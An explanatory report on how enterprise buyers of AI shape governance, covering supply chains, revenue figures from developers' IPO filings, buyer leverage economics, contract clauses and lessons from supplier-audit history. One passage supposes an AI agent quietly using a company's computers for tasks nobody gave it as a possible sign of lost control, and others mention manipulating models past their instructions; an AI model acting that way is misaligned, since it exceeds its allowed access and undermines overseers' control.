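# How enterprise buyers influence AI governance standards and oversight

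## Who are the enterprise buyers, and where are the rules for AI made?

Enterprise buyers, or adopters, are large organisations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) for their own work or products and do not train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Banks, airlines, manufacturers and drug makers are typical examples. Companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, contracts and company policies that limits how developers build and test their models and how everyone else uses them. Enterprise buyers are subject to these rules. They also supply much of the developers' income, so some people who work on AI safety hope that customers could push developers towards safer practice.

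### One purchase, four companies

Suppose a bank wants a tool that answers its customers' written questions. It signs a contract with a software firm that sells customer-service products to many companies. The software firm pays to use a frontier developer's language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply. The model runs in the data centres of a cloud company, which rents out computing power. The software firm is an integrator, meaning that it builds another company's model into a product and sells that product. The bank is the deployer, the legal and policy word for an organisation that puts an AI system to use.

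The term "deployer" covers far more organisations than "enterprise buyer". Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority is a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A two-person estate agency that uses a chatbot is therefore a deployer, as is a bank that uses one.

When a customer of the bank asks about a card fee, the integrator's product adds instructions that the customer never sees (stay polite, discuss only banking, hand over to a person if money is missing). It looks up the bank's fee schedule, and perhaps the customer's account, and sends all of this text to the model with the question. The model drafts a reply, and the product runs whatever checks the integrator has built before showing it to the customer. If the reply names the wrong fee, the cause could be an out-of-date fee schedule, the integrator's instructions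 or the model, and probably no single company has enough evidence to tell which.

The bank has the conversations, the complaints and the bill, but it can't see the model's training data or most of the developer's internal test results. Unless the contract requires notice, it may not learn that the integrator has switched to a newer model. The integrator knows its own instructions and checks in detail and can compare failures across many clients, but it knows the model mainly by sending text in and reading the output. The developer knows most about the model, including how training went, which failures turned up in testing and what it fixed before release. It may know almost nothing about the bank, because cloud hosting can keep customers' messages out of its reach. The cloud company runs the machines and often collects the money. Anthropic warned prospective investors that cloud providers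 can see its prices and commercial terms, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on the company's draft prospectus.

Each company in this chain has different responsibilities. The bank answers to its customers and its supervisor for what the tool tells people, much as it would for an outsourced call centre. The integrator must deliver what its contract with the bank promises. The developer has obligations to the integrator or the cloud company under its terms of sale, and to governments under laws such as the AI Act, which places some duties directly on makers of general-purpose models. The cloud company is responsible for the uptime and security of its machines. The bank may have no contract with the developer, in which case it has to make requests through the integrator. Many of the biggest buyers use fewer intermediaries by buying from the developer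 directly or through a cloud company's marketplace.

People in the bank's position complain about this arrangement. Fathom's *The Deployers Shaping the Future of the American Economy* reports on a May 2026 briefing for congressional staff at which a hospital group, a media company, a payroll provider and a retailers' association described using AI that they had not fully built and could not fully see into. They also complained that AI policy discussions leave them out. David Reich of Mount Sinai Health System told the staff that a health system takes on all of the liability when it adopts an outside company's product. Hensey Fenton, a lawyer at Comcast NBCUniversal, was less sure: "we don't know where liability starts, and we don't know where liability ends". Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, chose the panel, so the panel's enthusiasm for verification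 is weak evidence of what buyers in general want. The complaint about visibility is more credible because it follows from how the supply chain works.

Fenton's uncertainty seems closer to the law than Reich's certainty. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the registration document for its planned share sale, told investors it remains unclear when the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) legally bind the organisation deploying it. Anthropic also does not know whether the limits on liability in its contracts will hold up. An agent that can issue refunds or change account details can cause much bigger problems than a chatbot that misquotes a fee, and buyers are signing contracts for agents before courts have settled who pays for the agents' mistakes.

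### Companies with several roles

The largest technology companies each fill several of the roles of buyer, integrator, developer and host. Google trains frontier models, rents out computing power, puts AI into the office software it sells, and uses AI across its own business. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, and they host and resell other companies' models.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, supply much of its computing and resell its models. They also compete with Anthropic, as 龙 points out. Microsoft resells the models too, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing from the three companies. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and the two companies kept roughly 16 cents of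 each dollar. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) puts the share that came through cloud providers at 48% for 2026 so far.

Companies that both use and sell AI make it hard to count "buyers". Microsoft uses AI on an enormous scale, but it also sells models and computing. When it joins a committee or signs a statement alongside companies that use AI, its view of a proposed rule may depend more on its interests as a seller. The safest course is to leave Microsoft, Google and Amazon out when asking what enterprise buyers want, but that isn't always possible because surveys and membership lists often include them with other companies.

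### How much of the money comes from business customers

Business customers now provide most of the revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. A comparable share is hard to work out for Google because it also runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June, before Anthropic published its accounts, that enterprise customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The company's own filing also contains an 80% figure, but that is the share of first-half revenue from usage-based sales, in which customers pay for the amount they use. Franzen puts total revenue for that half-year at $16.3 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. If PitchBook's share still held, business customers paid Anthropic about $13 billion in that quarter.

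At the start of 2026, OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August. By then, business sales had already overtaken consumer sales, though Friar had earlier expected the two to draw level only at the end of the year. *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, relays those figures from CNBC. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that business customers bring in more than half of revenue. By the end of November, the company was earning revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% short of its target, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, a business share of more than half would be over $25 billion a year. These are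 executives' statements from a company preparing to sell shares, which gives it a reason to stress business sales, but the shift toward business isn't in much doubt.

The two companies' revenue totals aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. 龙 notes that OpenAI has told investors and staff this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules call for reporting the full amount because it sets the price and delivers the service.

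A bigger problem is that "business customers" is a much wider group than enterprise buyers, because it also includes start-ups, small firms and integrators. In the example, the developer's customer list includes the integrator instead of the bank. Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but the company didn't name them, so you can't tell from the accounts alone whether they use the model themselves or resell it inside a product. Its customer base has since broadened. McEachran reports that the five largest customers made up about a quarter of 2026 revenue, with none above 10%. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September 30, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. Many of those must be enterprise buyers in the strict sense, but nobody has published how many.

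### Where the rules are made

Legislatures make the rules with the widest reach. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that build AI systems and companies that deploy them. Several U.S. states, including California, have also passed AI laws.

Sector regulators, such as bank supervisors, medicines agencies and aviation authorities, apply existing law to AI within their industries. A bank supervisor can question a bank about its chatbot at any time, but it usually has much less power over the company that trained the model behind it.

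Standards bodies write technical and management requirements in committees of companies, experts and officials. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) develop AI standards jointly, including ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to accompany the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes guidance, including its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Following a standard or framework is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

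Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, mostly by agreement with the developers. Independent evaluators outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research, do similar work with whatever access developers grant them. Neither group writes binding rules, but their findings can affect whether and how a developer releases a model. Frontier developers also write their own safety policies, and much of what they do about the gravest risks is based on those policies.

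An enterprise buyer can try to influence the rules for AI in four ways. It can negotiate contracts with its suppliers, send staff to the committees that write standards, or join a coalition of companies that publishes shared demands. It can also try to influence legislation, by lobbying or by answering consultations, in which a government or regulator invites comments on a draft rule. Negotiating a contract is the only option that a buyer such as a bank can pursue on its own, and the contract affects only the supplier who signs it. A law or a widely used standard can affect every developer at once, but the bank is only one of hundreds of parties trying to shape it.

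### Two meanings of "safety"

Buyers and developers often mean different things by "AI safety". Product safety means protecting the customer from errors, data leaks, insecure software and downtime. Wide-scale risk is the risk of harm that falls mostly on people outside the sale, such as misuse of a model for a major attack or loss of human control over it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

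If the bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee or reveals one customer's balance to another, the bank has to issue refunds, handle complaints and perhaps pay a fine, so it has good reason to press its supplier for a fix. But if a criminal group uses the same underlying model, through its own account, to break into a hospital's network, the bank's chatbot would work as well as before, and the bank's own records would show no sign of the attack.

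Some measures serve both purposes. A defence that stops strangers from talking a model out of its instructions protects the bank from embarrassment and also makes serious misuse harder. Human oversight of agents serves both purposes too. According to Franzen, Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. That could lead to a batch of wrong payments at a bank, and could contribute to a loss of control in a system with far more power and access. The overlap also makes it easy to present wide-scale risk as an ordinary business matter. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read Anthropic's filing closely, objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats keeping models to their makers' intentions as a mundane problem.

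The bodies that oversee AI tend to specialise along the same line. A bank supervisor is mainly concerned with harm to the bank, its customers and the financial system. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether people can get round a frontier model's safeguards. It does not assess what a model will do inside a particular organisation or industry, as the business magazine Raconteur warns procurement teams, and it offers no guidance on deploying one safely. A bank would be wrong to treat the institute's tests of a model as evidence about its own chatbot, or to infer from a well-behaved chatbot that the underlying model poses no danger to anyone else.

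## Why would a developer change its safety practices because a customer asks?

A frontier developer has a commercial reason to grant a customer's request when refusing would cost more than agreeing. Refusing costs money only if the customer would then spend less or go elsewhere, so what a buyer can get depends mostly on how likely the developer thinks that is. Managers sometimes agree because they think the customer is right, but someone who isn't a customer could persuade them with the same argument.

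### What gives a buyer leverage

Large customers have the most obvious leverage. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's two biggest customers in 2025 paid about $550 million each, and losing either would have hurt the company. But some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer several developers' models. If so, they were integrators rather than enterprise buyers. Anthropic's revenue has also grown so much that a customer spending $10 million a year now provides about 0.015% of it, judging by the third quarter of 2026.

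The customer must also be able to leave. Contractually, that is easy for many of Anthropic's large customers, who have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, as 程 reports. Anthropic, meanwhile, has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over ten years and can't cancel 80% of it, a mismatch Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. With those bills, Anthropic has to worry about losing customers in large numbers.

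A bank that has spent months testing a model, tuning its instructions and getting approval from its risk committee would have to repeat much of that work if it switched developers. Buyers seem reluctant to switch even when it is technically simple. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which only their makers control, handled about 80% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models, between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, while open models, which anyone can download, cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, reports that companies with critical tasks will pay high prices.

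A company that won't accept slightly lower quality to save most of its bill probably won't accept it in exchange for a safety practice either. This inference rests on old data, and some firms do switch models. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, though apparently because of the price.

A buyer's threat to leave is also much more believable if a rival frontier developer offers the practice it wants. If none does, the buyer's only alternative is a weaker model or no model. Competition also makes some requests very expensive to grant. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. A request that adds a month of testing before each release could therefore cost far more than one that adds a yearly audit.

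Finally, buyers have to be able to tell whether the developer did what they asked. A bank can test whether a chatbot leaks account details, but it can't find out how thoroughly the developer tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, a developer can save money by testing less carefully and still keep their business.

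### How many customers does it take?

Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer $40 million a year, and each large customer brings in $10 million of yearly profit. If four customers are certain to leave without the measure and would stay with it, the measure pays for itself. Few such threats are certain. If each customer has a 25% chance of leaving, the developer expects to lose $2.5 million per customer by refusing, so it takes sixteen to justify the measure. In general, the measure pays when

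n × p × v ≥ C,

where n is the number of customers asking, p is how much the measure lowers each one's chance of leaving, v is the yearly profit from each and C is the yearly cost of the measure.

Here p measures only how much a refusal raises the chance that a customer leaves. If a customer has a 30% chance of leaving anyway, over price or quality, and a refusal raises it to 35%, p is only 5%, and the developer would need eighty such customers. About 250 customers spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, and only some of them can bring in that much profit, so eighty would be a large share of its biggest accounts. For most safety requests, 5% may well be more realistic than 25%.

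Buyers also face what economists call free-riding. Pressing a developer takes lawyers' time and delays projects, but if the developer gives way, even customers that never asked get the benefit. Suppose twenty customers want the $40 million measure, which is worth $3 million a year to each, and pressing for it costs each $500,000. With p at 25%, the developer gives way if sixteen of them press. Any one customer can therefore stay quiet, save its $500,000 and still expect to get the measure. But if five do this, only fifteen are left, and the developer refuses because it expects to lose $37.5 million by refusing, which is less than the $40 million cost of the measure.

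Buyers can also fail by asking for different things. If the sixteen customers split into four groups that each want a different $40 million measure, only $10 million of expected profit depends on each measure, and the developer refuses all four. If all sixteen agree on one measure, the developer accepts it.

The main argument for a shared standard is that a developer can satisfy every buyer with one set of evidence. A standard also makes buyers less tempted to leave the asking to others, because a purchasing department can add a line to its checklist with almost no effort and doesn't have to work out the request for itself. And if a competent outsider checks the supplier against the standard, the buyer no longer has to judge work it can't see. But a standard doesn't make an individual customer want a safety measure more, and for some measures weak demand is the bigger problem.

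### Harm that falls on other people

So far, the buyers have wanted the safety measure for their own benefit. According to the externality objection, they have very little reason to want measures against wide-scale risk, because most of the harm would fall on others.

If a disaster would cost the world $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A measure that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year to society, so it is worth doing at a cost of $40 million a year. A customer that would bear one ten-thousandth of the loss, or $10 million, gets $5,000 a year of that benefit, which might not cover the legal fees for a contract clause requiring the measure. The developer would need 8,000 such customers, each paying the full value of its benefit, to cover its cost.

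These numbers are invented, but changing them would do little to strengthen the customer's motive. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10, the measure would be worth $5 billion to society but only $500,000 to the customer. Whatever the size of the risk, a self-interested customer values the measure at one ten-thousandth of what it is worth to society. Directors who care about the public for its own sake would value it more highly, but they would have to justify the expense to shareholders, and changing supplier is an indirect way to help the public.

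One reply is that product safety and wide-scale risk overlap. An agent that quietly uses a company's computers for tasks nobody gave it wastes the company's money, and the same behaviour in a more powerful system could be a sign that people are losing control of it. If customers' complaints make the developer fix this, the public also gets its $50 million of benefit. The reply is fairly convincing for agents' reliability and for defences against manipulation.

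Customer pressure does nothing for safety measures that the customer never encounters, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even where the customer's interests overlap with public safety, the customer may settle for a cheaper fix that protects only itself. For example, a filter in a bank's chatbot can stop strangers from misusing it while leaving the underlying model just as open to misuse through other accounts.

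Another reply is that the law can make the buyer bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. If a customer had to pay 5% of the disaster's cost, its interest in the measure would rise from $5,000 a year to $2.5 million, enough to justify hard negotiation. But 5% of $100 billion is $5 billion, and a company that would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion has no financial reason to worry about the remaining $4 billion. Courts would also look for some connection between the buyer and the harm, and a bank has done nothing to be liable for when criminals misuse the same model elsewhere. Making buyers liable therefore works best for harm that passes through their own systems. For other harm, it makes more sense to hold the developer liable, which gives it a reason to act whether or not a customer asks.

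Insurance can combine many customers' small stakes into one large stake. An insurer that covered a thousand of these customers would carry a tenth of the loss, so the measure would be worth $5 million a year to it. That holds only if the policies cover the disaster in full, and an insurer can limit its loss by capping its payout or excluding catastrophes.

Sector regulation probably gives customers a stronger reason to ask for safety evidence. A bank supervisor can require every bank to get the same evidence from its AI suppliers and can fine a bank that doesn't. The fine doesn't depend on a disaster happening, so the bank has a reason to comply even if it would bear little of the loss. The rule also stops banks from leaving the asking to others. The weakness is that a bank supervisor's remit easily covers data leaks and outages but not biological weapons.

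### How buyers' demands have worked in older markets

Public anger can also give a buyer a reason to address harm to other people. Critics attacked Nike over low pay and abuse at the factories that made its shoes, and in 1992 the company wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers. The workers who were harmed were not parties to the sale between Nike and the factory owner, so the case is a fairly close parallel to wide-scale risk.

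*Does Private Compliance Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, 2013) studied Nike's audits of more than 900 suppliers across fifty countries. An earlier version, *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006), gives the detailed numbers. Factories scored 65% on average in Nike's most thorough audit, and scores tended to rise when Nike audited a factory again. Nike's local staff also graded each factory from A to D, partly on what they saw during visits. But of 763 factories with more than one grade, 22% improved, 42% stayed the same and 36% got worse. Interviews with Nike's staff suggested that the scores and grades differed because some factories were learning to prepare their documents, and perhaps to coach their workers, for the audit.

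Nike's own purchasing made its code harder for factories to follow. When a product sold better than expected, apparel companies told their suppliers to deliver more immediately or lose the business, and the factories ignored the code's limits on overtime. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Firms*, a summary of Locke's research for students, reports that compliance levelled off at between 50% and 60%. A bank could easily do the same to an AI supplier if its risk team asked for longer testing while its business units asked for the newest model right away.

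A larger share of a factory's output didn't seem to help Nike either. Locke and colleagues found that factories that gave more of their capacity to Nike scored lower, after controlling for country, industry and size. They suggest that several brands making similar demands may achieve more than one dominant customer can. That would fit the case for a shared standard, though the correlation could have other causes. *Production Goes Global* (2018), a study of Hewlett-Packard's suppliers in seven countries, also found that buyer power was a poor predictor of compliance. The country mattered more, and factories did better where civil society and regulators were stronger.

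Locke thought that private programmes could work when buyers and suppliers had long relationships and cooperated closely. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) later found that cooperation wasn't enough at the clothing retailer Gap. It used records from more than 1,000 factories between 2010 and 2019 to compare factories just below the pass mark in Gap's audits with those just above it, which should be alike in most other ways. Until mid-2016, a failing grade brought a complaint and some help, and had almost no effect on later compliance. After that, Gap also warned failing factories that it might stop buying from them, and a failing grade then raised a factory's chance of passing later audits by 22 percentage points. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Distelhorst and Amengual, 2025) reports that the effect was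 largest where suppliers faced more competition or had dealt with Gap for longer.

The Gap result is good evidence that a believable threat to leave changes what suppliers do. But a big retailer can replace a clothing factory far more easily than a bank can replace a frontier developer, and the factory needs the retailer's orders far more than Anthropic needs any one bank.

Even the U.S. Department of Defense, which has more buying power than any bank, struggled to find out whether its suppliers were keeping their promises. Schoemaker (2024) draws lessons for AI from the department's cybersecurity rules in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At first, the department let suppliers assess their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the required controls,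 including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% said they complied, based on their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum requirements.

The department had tried to fix this by requiring on-site checks before it awarded a contract. Suppliers and government agencies objected to the burden and to the use of private auditors, and the department cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. An audit and certificate cost a supplier about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. That difference would be trivial for a frontier developer, so cost is a weaker objection in AI, though secrecy may be a stronger one.

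Schoemaker also describes some successes. Contract terms got more suppliers to report security incidents, and the government's cybersecurity framework became a de facto standard well beyond government suppliers. The second claim is based on a government summary of public comments, which is weaker evidence than the audits.

Green building offers better evidence that a buyer's requirement can spread. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studies Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a voluntary certificate run by a nonprofit. The rules didn't apply to private builders. The study matched 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and similar enthusiasm for the environment, measured by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. Between 2001 and 2008, private builders in the cities with a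 rule registered about 2.1 more LEED projects a year than builders in the matched cities, an increase of 30%. In neighbouring cities with no rule, registrations were 12% higher than in their own matched cities.

The likely explanation is that the cities helped break a deadlock. Builders didn't want to commit to LEED while few architects and contractors knew the standard, and architects and contractors didn't want to train for it without clients. Cities that promised to build to the standard gave them clients, and the number of accredited professionals there rose by about 22%. Something similar could happen with auditors of AI models, who need paying customers before they invest in the skills.

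The result isn't conclusive. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the 26 cities before and after their rules, the increase was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the neighbouring cities. They also counted registrations, which show only that a builder intends to get a certificate. Evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where the buyer has a small share of the market or where suppliers gain little directly from meeting the standard. Governments account for about a quarter of U.S. spending on maintenance and repair construction, and certified buildings earn 3% to 5% more in rent. AI developers would similarly gain from meeting a data protection standard, because customers will pay for it. They would gain much less in extra sales from meeting a standard for preventing catastrophic misuse, and no single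 company buys close to a quarter of a frontier developer's output.

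## What do buyers put into contracts, and what do developers accept?

A large company makes most of its requests to an AI supplier during its vendor-risk review, the checks it does before signing a contract and while the contract runs. The review usually has seven steps: intake, questionnaire, evidence, negotiation, approval, monitoring and exit. The details vary by company, but a bank that wants a customer chatbot would go through something like the following.

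### From first request to exit

The manager who wants the chatbot files a request that describes the chatbot's purpose, the data it will access and the people who will rely on its answers. The bank's risk team uses the request to decide how thorough the review should be, and can refuse it immediately if the bank bans that use of AI. The bank has not yet asked the supplier for anything at this point.

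The team then sends the supplier a questionnaire about security, data, testing and subcontractors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied one such questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, in which a coalition of U.S. state and local governments asks AI suppliers 23 open-ended questions. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people on both sides. Governments wanted the answers to judge risk, but suppliers often treated the form as marketing or a low-risk chore, and many answers lacked detail about how the system worked and how the supplier had tested it. The form did help start a conversation. A bank can promise confidentiality, which may get it franker answers than a form the public can read.

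The bank then asks for evidence, such as test results, outside auditors' reports and certificates, and runs its own tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a file on each supplier that records the supplier's duties under the EU's AI Act, its published summary of training data and its certificates.

Missing evidence can end a purchase if the buyer has a rule about it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study, describes a supplier that told a city official that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy classed that answer as unacceptable, and the official used her authority to cancel the purchase. Suppliers also refused to tell other city employees how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data.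 Many of these employees felt they had no leverage.

While the risk team checks the evidence, the bank's lawyers negotiate the contract. A committee or senior manager then approves the purchase, rejects it or attaches conditions. Although this is the formal point for stopping a purchase, staff may have spent months on the tool by then, and price or quality can outweigh a safety concern that only lowers a score. A demand has much more force if it is a minimum requirement that the manager who wants the tool can't waive. Such a requirement usually takes effect before the approval stage, when the supplier fails to produce the evidence or refuses the clause.

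Buyers seem to be checking AI software more. In an April 2025 survey of 1,169 business decision-makers by G2, a software review site, most companies had added stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology, CFO Dive reports. Nearly half of the enterprise buyers had also switched software providers to get better AI features, so a supplier with a better product may still lose little business because of the stricter checks.

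After signing, the bank has to monitor a product that can change even if the bank does nothing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models first tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and another was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. If a bank had tested that model for bias in 2025, its result would have been out of date, and it could not have told this from the model's replies.

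*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises buyers to update the supplier's file whenever the model version changes. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends logging the version behind every output, so that a bank can trace a sudden drop in performance to a supplier's update. It also recommends that contracts let the bank rerun the logged version with different inputs, though this right is of little use once the developer has retired that version.

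When the contract ends, the bank needs its data back, proof that the supplier has deleted its own copies, and enough time to move to a replacement. Getting enough time is the most likely problem. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and a bank could easily need longer than that to approve another supplier.

### What the main clauses do

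Lawyers broadly agree on what a buyer should ask for. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists testing information, audit rights, notice of model changes and incidents, and help with leaving the supplier among its priorities. A model contract addendum described by Business Law Today (2024) adds data ownership and the supplier's guarantees of accuracy and legal compliance.

The table compares the main clauses with the standard business terms of two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's come from its commercial terms and its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). OpenAI's come from the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* and its own *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). A newer version of the OpenAI agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. The site's summary of the newer version, *OpenAI Business Terms*,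 lists the same liability cap and an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of customer data | No training on what customers send or receive | No use to develop or improve services unless the customer agrees |
| Incident notice | Within 48 hours of learning of a personal data breach | "Without undue delay" after learning of a personal data breach |
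| Notice of model changes | No clause | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do; the customer then has five business days to say it is leaving |
| Audit rights | Outside auditors' reports on request; the customer may audit data protection at its own expense, normally once a year | Outside auditors' reports once a year; an audit where data protection law requires it, at the customer's expense, though a summary report may replace it |
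| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims over the service or its outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service or its outputs |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

The data clause is the clearest gain for buyers. It bars a developer from training on a bank's conversations, because a model trained on them could reveal private details in its answers to other people. Consumers often get less protection. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the consumer terms of six generative AI services and found that using people's data for training by default is a continuing problem.

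Both developers' incident-notice clauses cover only personal data. If a developer discovered that strangers could easily override its model's instructions, neither clause would require it to tell the bank. Even when there is a data breach, a bank that buys through an integrator may learn of it late, because the developer notifies the integrator, which then has to notify the bank.

Developers' commitments to give notice of model changes are even weaker. OpenAI's clause covers a service that loses functions, but a model can become more biased or easier to manipulate without losing any. Facchini also found notice periods of zero to six months for retiring or changing models, set out in documentation that developers can edit at any time. In both cases that Facchini could check, the developer gave less notice than it had promised.

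The audit rights concern the handling of personal data, so a customer can't use them to inspect how a developer tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic lets customers use audit results only to meet their own regulators' audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is following the data addendum.

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover certain losses or legal claims that its customer faces. If a publisher sued the bank over text a model had written, the developer would defend the case and pay any damages. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Google makes a similar promise for generative AI in its cloud and office products, and calls the willingness to indemnify the clearest sign that a company has obtained proper consent for its training data. That seems too generous, because a rich company can offer an indemnity without having obtained that consent, in order to win sales, and pay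 for any lawsuits from the revenue.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude outputs from the indemnity if the customer has modified them or combined them with another company's product, as integrators often do. The indemnity also covers only the company that signed the contract with the developer, so a bank that buys through an integrator has to get its own indemnity from the integrator.

Neither developer's indemnity covers a chatbot that quotes the wrong fee or a model that treats loan applicants unfairly. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise customers to ask for cover against biased or inaccurate outputs. The developer will probably refuse, and they suggest using that refusal as leverage to get bias detection or human review instead. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract-software company ThoughtRiver, lists audit rights, incident notice and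 limits on training as becoming standard, while accuracy guarantees and liability for false answers remain in dispute.

The liability cap limits what a customer can recover for everything else. Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year and an AI agent sends $30 million to the wrong accounts. Even if the bank proves that the developer broke the contract, it would normally recover at most $2 million, a year's fees. If the developer were OpenAI, the bank might not be able to prove a breach, because OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for the actions of OpenAI's agents. For test versions of products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less.

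OpenAI asks more of its suppliers after a security incident than it promises its own customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to repay OpenAI's costs, including call centres and credit monitoring for the people affected where the law requires them or the parties agree on them. OpenAI promises its customers "reasonable assistance", and they can claim damages up to the liability cap.

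None of these clauses requires a developer to test for wide-scale risk. The terms that deal most directly with misuse bind the customer instead. Anthropic's customers must follow its usage policy and answer reasonable questions about how they use the model. If a customer breaks the policy, Anthropic can suspend it and does not have to pay for losses the suspension causes.

### How often suppliers agree

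Most signed contracts are confidential, so counts of what suppliers accept are rare. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI suppliers' contracts with ordinary contracts for online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Only 17% of AI suppliers promised to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of software suppliers. The same share of AI suppliers guaranteed that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of software suppliers. Liability was capped by 88% of AI suppliers and 81% of software suppliers. A third of AI suppliers offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

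AI suppliers' terms differ most from the frontier developers' terms on data use. In Mack's figures, 92% of AI suppliers claimed rights over customers' data beyond what they needed to provide the service. Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out training on business customers' data by default. A bank that checks only the developer's terms could therefore miss a much less protective clause in the integrator's contract.

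Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, and TermScout has an interest in showing that contracts need certifying. The figures also don't show whether a supplier refused a missing clause or no customer requested it.

Some integrators pass rights on to their customers. BRYTER, whose software includes Anthropic's models, promises in its *Addendum Claude* to tell customers if the legal basis for sending their data to Anthropic changes, and lets them stop using the models immediately if it does. This right is useful to a European company, but it concerns data transfers and wouldn't help if the model became less safe.

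Ordinary customers' terms have improved a little over time. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 had the same 12-month cap as the 2025 agreement but did not promise audit reports or notice when a service lost functions.

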